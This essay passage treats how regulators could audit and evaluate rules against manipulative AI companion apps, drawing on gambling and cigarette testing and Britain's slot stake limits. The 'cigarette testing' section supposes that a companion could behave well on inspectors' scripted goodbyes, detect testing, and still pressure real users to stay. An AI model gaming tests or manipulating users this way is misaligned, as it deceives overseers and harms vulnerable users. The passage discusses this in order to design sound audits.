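Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of goodbyes. The interval runs from about 2.8% to 5.2%, so the inspector can't rule out that the app exceeds the limit. If she finds 160 in 4,000 goodbyes, the rate is still 4%, but the interval narrows to about 3.4% to 4.6%, and the app passes.

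The rule has to specify whether the measured rate or the top of the interval must be below 5%. If only the measured rate counts, an app with a true rate of 6% will pass about one in ten audits of 1,000 goodbyes each. If the company could commission ten such audits and submit the best, it would have about a 65% chance of passing. The regulator should therefore order the audit itself or make companies register each one before it starts.

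The formula also assumes the goodbyes are independent. They might not be if an inspector tests 40 characters 100 times each, because a character that is clingy at one goodbye is likely to be clingy at others. If replies from the same character have a correlation of just 0.05, the 4,000 goodbyes carry about as much information as 670 independent ones. The top of the interval rises to 5.5%, and the app no longer passes. Testing 4,000 different characters once each would avoid this problem.

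Errors in judging replies also affect the result. If an AI judge catches 80% of manipulative goodbyes and wrongly flags 3% of innocent ones, an app with a true rate of 4% would score 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.03 = 6.1% and fail. People should check a random sample of the judge's decisions so that the inspector can correct the total.

Even at a true rate of 4%, someone who says goodbye every night gets about fifteen manipulative replies a year. Those replies may come mostly from a few characters, so the rule should also set a limit for each character.

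### Tests that harmful products can pass

Gambling machines illustrate the uses and limits of certification. Before a machine reaches a casino, a government or independent laboratory checks that its results are random and that it pays back the required share of stakes. The laboratory also records a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. An inspector can later check whether the software on the casino floor still produces the same code.

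A machine can pass all these checks and still present losses as wins. In 1989 Nevada stopped one manufacturer from using software that picked a near miss to display after the player had already lost. But it still allowed virtual reels, which can also produce extra near misses. The laboratories tested whether the game was fair, but a fair game can still be very hard to stop playing.

Britain is adding some protections against harm to its standards for gambling machines. *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that new higher-stakes machines will need time and loss limits and an on-screen display of how much the player has won or lost overall. They cannot have features that speed up play or let the player stop the reels early. Existing machines are exempt, but a rule for AI companions would not need this exemption because a company can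 update every copy of its software at once.

Companion companies could also file a fingerprint for each combination of model, character instructions and settings, so that the regulator could check that users have the version it tested. This would be harder during live experiments, when an app may run a dozen versions at once. The company would have to file a fingerprint for each, and the regulator could test a random sample.

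Cigarette testing is the stronger warning because the official smoking machine gave precise, repeatable readings but didn't reproduce how people smoked. In the early 1980s, Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay brand as having only one milligram of tar. Air channels in the filter stayed open in the machine, but smokers' lips could press them shut, exposing smokers to more tar than the machine measured. The Federal Trade Commission concluded in 1983 that the proper figure was between three and seven milligrams.

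A companion could pass a goodbye test in much the same way. A company might train it to reply politely to "I'm logging off now", the kind of phrase an inspector would use, while it still presses a user who types "my eyes are closing" to stay. The model might also detect that it is being tested, a possibility Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not rule out in their results. Inspectors should keep their scripts secret, change them often and compare the results with a sample of real conversations.

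In 2000, Canada addressed weaknesses in the smoking-machine test by adding a more intense version, with bigger, more frequent puffs and the filter holes blocked. This brought the readings closer to what a heavy smoker might inhale, though no machine setting matches every smoker. Companion tests likewise need to cover a range of users, including one who is lonely, one who is drunk and one who has tried to quit three times.

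### Britain's 2025 stake limits

Measuring the effect of a rule is harder than testing a product, as Britain's limits on online slots show. From 9 April 2025 no adult could bet more than £5 on a spin, and from 21 May the limit for people aged 18 to 24 was £2. The Gambling Commission compared January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, using data from the largest operators. Dividing the 2026 totals by the reported growth gives the approximate totals for 2025:

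| Online slots, January to March | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | about 171 million | 202 million | +18% |
| Yield per session | £4.01 | £3.82 | −5% |
| Total yield | about £690 million | £773 million | +12% |
| Spins | about 23.5 billion | 25.1 billion | +7% |
| Spins per session | 136 | 124 | −9% |
| Active accounts per month | about 4.5 million | 4.8 million | +6% |

Yield is what operators keep after paying winnings, so it is roughly what customers lose. The average loss per session fell by 5%, but the number of sessions rose by 18%, so total losses rose by 12% (1.18 × 3.82/4.01 = 1.12). A government press officer and a critic could therefore accurately report opposite trends.

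The fall in losses per session may not be real, however. Some operators changed how they measure session length during the year, and the Commission warns that this affects comparisons of the number of sessions. Suppose a woman plays for twenty minutes, takes a ten-minute break and plays for another twenty, losing £8 in all. If her operator used to count this as one session and now counts it as two, her average loss per session drops from £8 to £4, even though she hasn't changed how she plays.

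The number of spins doesn't depend on where a session begins and ends. Spins rose by 7% while yield rose by 12%, so the average loss per spin went up by about 5%. If sessions had grown only as fast as spins, yield per session would have risen to about £4.20. Yield per session fell only because each session had fewer spins, and a change in how sessions are counted would distort that number. It would also distort the share of sessions longer than an hour, which fell from 5.9% to 4.4%.

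### Why these figures don't measure harm

Total losses can rise while the people in most danger lose less. Suppose ten of a gambling site's customers lose £2,000 a month each and the other 990 lose £20. After a stake limit, the ten lose £1,000 each, but new games and advertising raise the others' losses to £35. Total losses rise by 12%, as they did in Britain, even though the limit has helped the ten. The opposite could also have happened, and we can't tell which from the published totals. They also don't show who borrowed money, missed the rent or tried to stop.

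The stake limits do allow one good comparison. People aged 24 and 26 are much alike, but the younger ones may bet only £2 a spin rather than £5. If the younger group's losses fell more than the older group's after May 2025, the lower limit is probably the reason. In its *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment*, the government had preferred one limit for everyone because it would be simpler, but that would have made this comparison impossible. The comparison can't show what the £5 limit did, because neither group may bet more than that.

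Researchers can use surveys to ask about harm directly, but the results can be biased. The Gambling Commission's main survey found that 49% of adults had gambled in the past four weeks, a figure the Commission says may be too high (Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission GSGB*). Britain's statistics regulator has told the Commission to explain the survey's bias more clearly (Tupikova (2026), in *OSR Tells Gambling Commission to Flag GSGB Survey Bias*). A constant bias does less damage to comparisons over time, but only if the survey's methods and the people who respond also stay the same.

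The government has commissioned the National Centre for Social Research to evaluate the stake limits and several other gambling reforms. *Evaluation update* (Sutcliffe, 2026) lists its sources as interviews, focus groups, diaries kept by young gamblers, surveys of customers and operators, and data from several operators. Sutcliffe promised a report by the end of 2026 but said it would not be definitive. In May a minister told Parliament that the findings would appear later in the year (Parallel Parliament, *Gambling*, 2026). The report does not seem to have come out by early December.

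The data series behind the table ended less than a year after the limits took effect. Grewal (2026), in *Closing the chapter on COVID*, explains that the series overlapped with the quarterly returns operators now file, and that the Commission wants to limit the burden on businesses. The Commission plans to expand a separate feed of data on customers' behaviour, which could be much more useful than the old averages if it follows individual accounts.

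### Setting up an evaluation before the rule starts

Suppose a state bars companion apps from manipulating users who say goodbye and from sending unsolicited messages. It should plan how to evaluate the rule when it writes it, because some of the evidence can't be recovered later.

Evaluators first need a baseline of at least six months. Companies may change their products as soon as a law looks likely to pass, so a baseline that starts after the vote could miss the worst behaviour. New York signed its new restrictions for minors about two months before they take effect, which leaves little time for a survey. A state in that position should at least order companies to keep their logs and copies of their old models.

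Introducing a rule in stages would provide the best comparison group. Companies already assign users to different versions at random, so the law could require them to give a random half of adult accounts the compliant version in January and the rest in July. Any difference between the two groups in the first six months would then very likely be due to the rule. Half the users would wait longer for protection, which may be acceptable for a rule on notifications, but a legislature should not delay a duty to respond to suicidal users or protections for children.

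A state that can't stagger the rule's start could compare itself with a state that has no such rule. This test is weaker because a company may change its app everywhere at once to avoid running two versions. The comparison would then show no effect even if the rule had worked.

### Heavy users and what to ask them

Evaluators should follow people who were heavy users before the rule began, because selecting the heaviest users again afterwards would mean comparing different people. The original group's use would probably fall even without the rule, since some people are heavy users only during a bad month, so the evaluation also needs a comparison group that the rule doesn't yet cover. Suppose the share who tried and failed to cut down drops from 20% to 16% in the group that started early and from 20% to 18% in the group still waiting. The rule then accounts for two percentage points of the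 four-point drop.

Detecting effects of that size requires a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 17%, a survey needs about 2,700 heavy users in each group. If heavy users are 5% of all users, a random sample would have to include 54,000 people per group. It would be far cheaper to have companies identify heavy users from their logs and invite the ones the regulator selects.

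The main outcome should be a problem that users would recognise, such as failing to cut down, losing sleep or seeing friends less than they want. The regulator should choose this outcome before the data arrive, or it will be tempted to report whichever figure improved. Hours of use are worth recording but aren't harmful in themselves. For this rule, the regulator could also use the logs to measure how many people leave within a minute of saying goodbye.

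The survey also has to measure harm caused by the rule, such as distress among users whose companion changes when the company replaces its model to comply. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found more than 80,000 posts about the end of AI relationships in a preliminary search of five Reddit communities. The regulator needs to know if the rule makes goodbyes easier but leaves many isolated people more distressed.

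### Displacement to other apps and downloadable models

Users may respond to a rule by moving to an app that ignores it. Norway's slot machine ban moved few players to other gambling, but companion users can switch simply by downloading another app. If heavy users spend six fewer hours a week on regulated apps and four more elsewhere, their total use falls by only two hours. Some switching is welcome, though, such as when a user leaves an app that pressures her to keep chatting for one that lets her stop.

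Gambling research suggests measuring a person's use of all companion apps, including those that ignore the rules, rather than counting how many people leave the compliant ones. A British study of bank records found that 91% of people who repeatedly paid illegal gambling sites also used licensed ones, according to *UKGC Study* (2026), an article on the trade site Gambling.com. *Gambling Commission* (2026), from the same site, reports that wariness of data checks is one reason people turn to illegal sites. Age checks could likewise push companion users towards apps that ignore the rules.

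Bank records would miss free companions. A panel of volunteers who share their phones' screen-time records would be a better source. Those records cover every app but don't show whether someone used ChatGPT for recipes or for comfort, so the volunteers would also have to answer survey questions about that. Models that people download and run on their own computers are the hardest to track because no company keeps a log. Download counts give a rough warning, but one person may download ten models and use none, so the survey should also cover the use of these models.

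### Access to data and a date for revision

Outside researchers need data on individual accounts, with names removed, and the right to publish without the company's approval. They can answer most questions from times, versions and settings, without the text of conversations. The law should require companies to give this access, because those that volunteer may well be the ones with the least to hide.

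Britain's trouble with sessions suggests keeping the raw timestamp of each message. The regulator could then define a session itself, perhaps as messages with no gap longer than thirty minutes, and recount earlier years if it changed the definition. Years would remain comparable even if a company refined its own way of counting sessions.

The law should also set a date, perhaps eighteen months after the start, by which the regulator must publish the results and decide whether to keep, change or drop the rule. It should specify in advance which results would lead to each decision. For example, it might extend the ban to curiosity hooks if goodbyes become less needy but people still stay as long, and relax the limit on messages if isolated users report losing contact they valued. The rule should stay in force until the regulator decides, because companies would have a reason to hand over their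 data late if it lapsed automatically.
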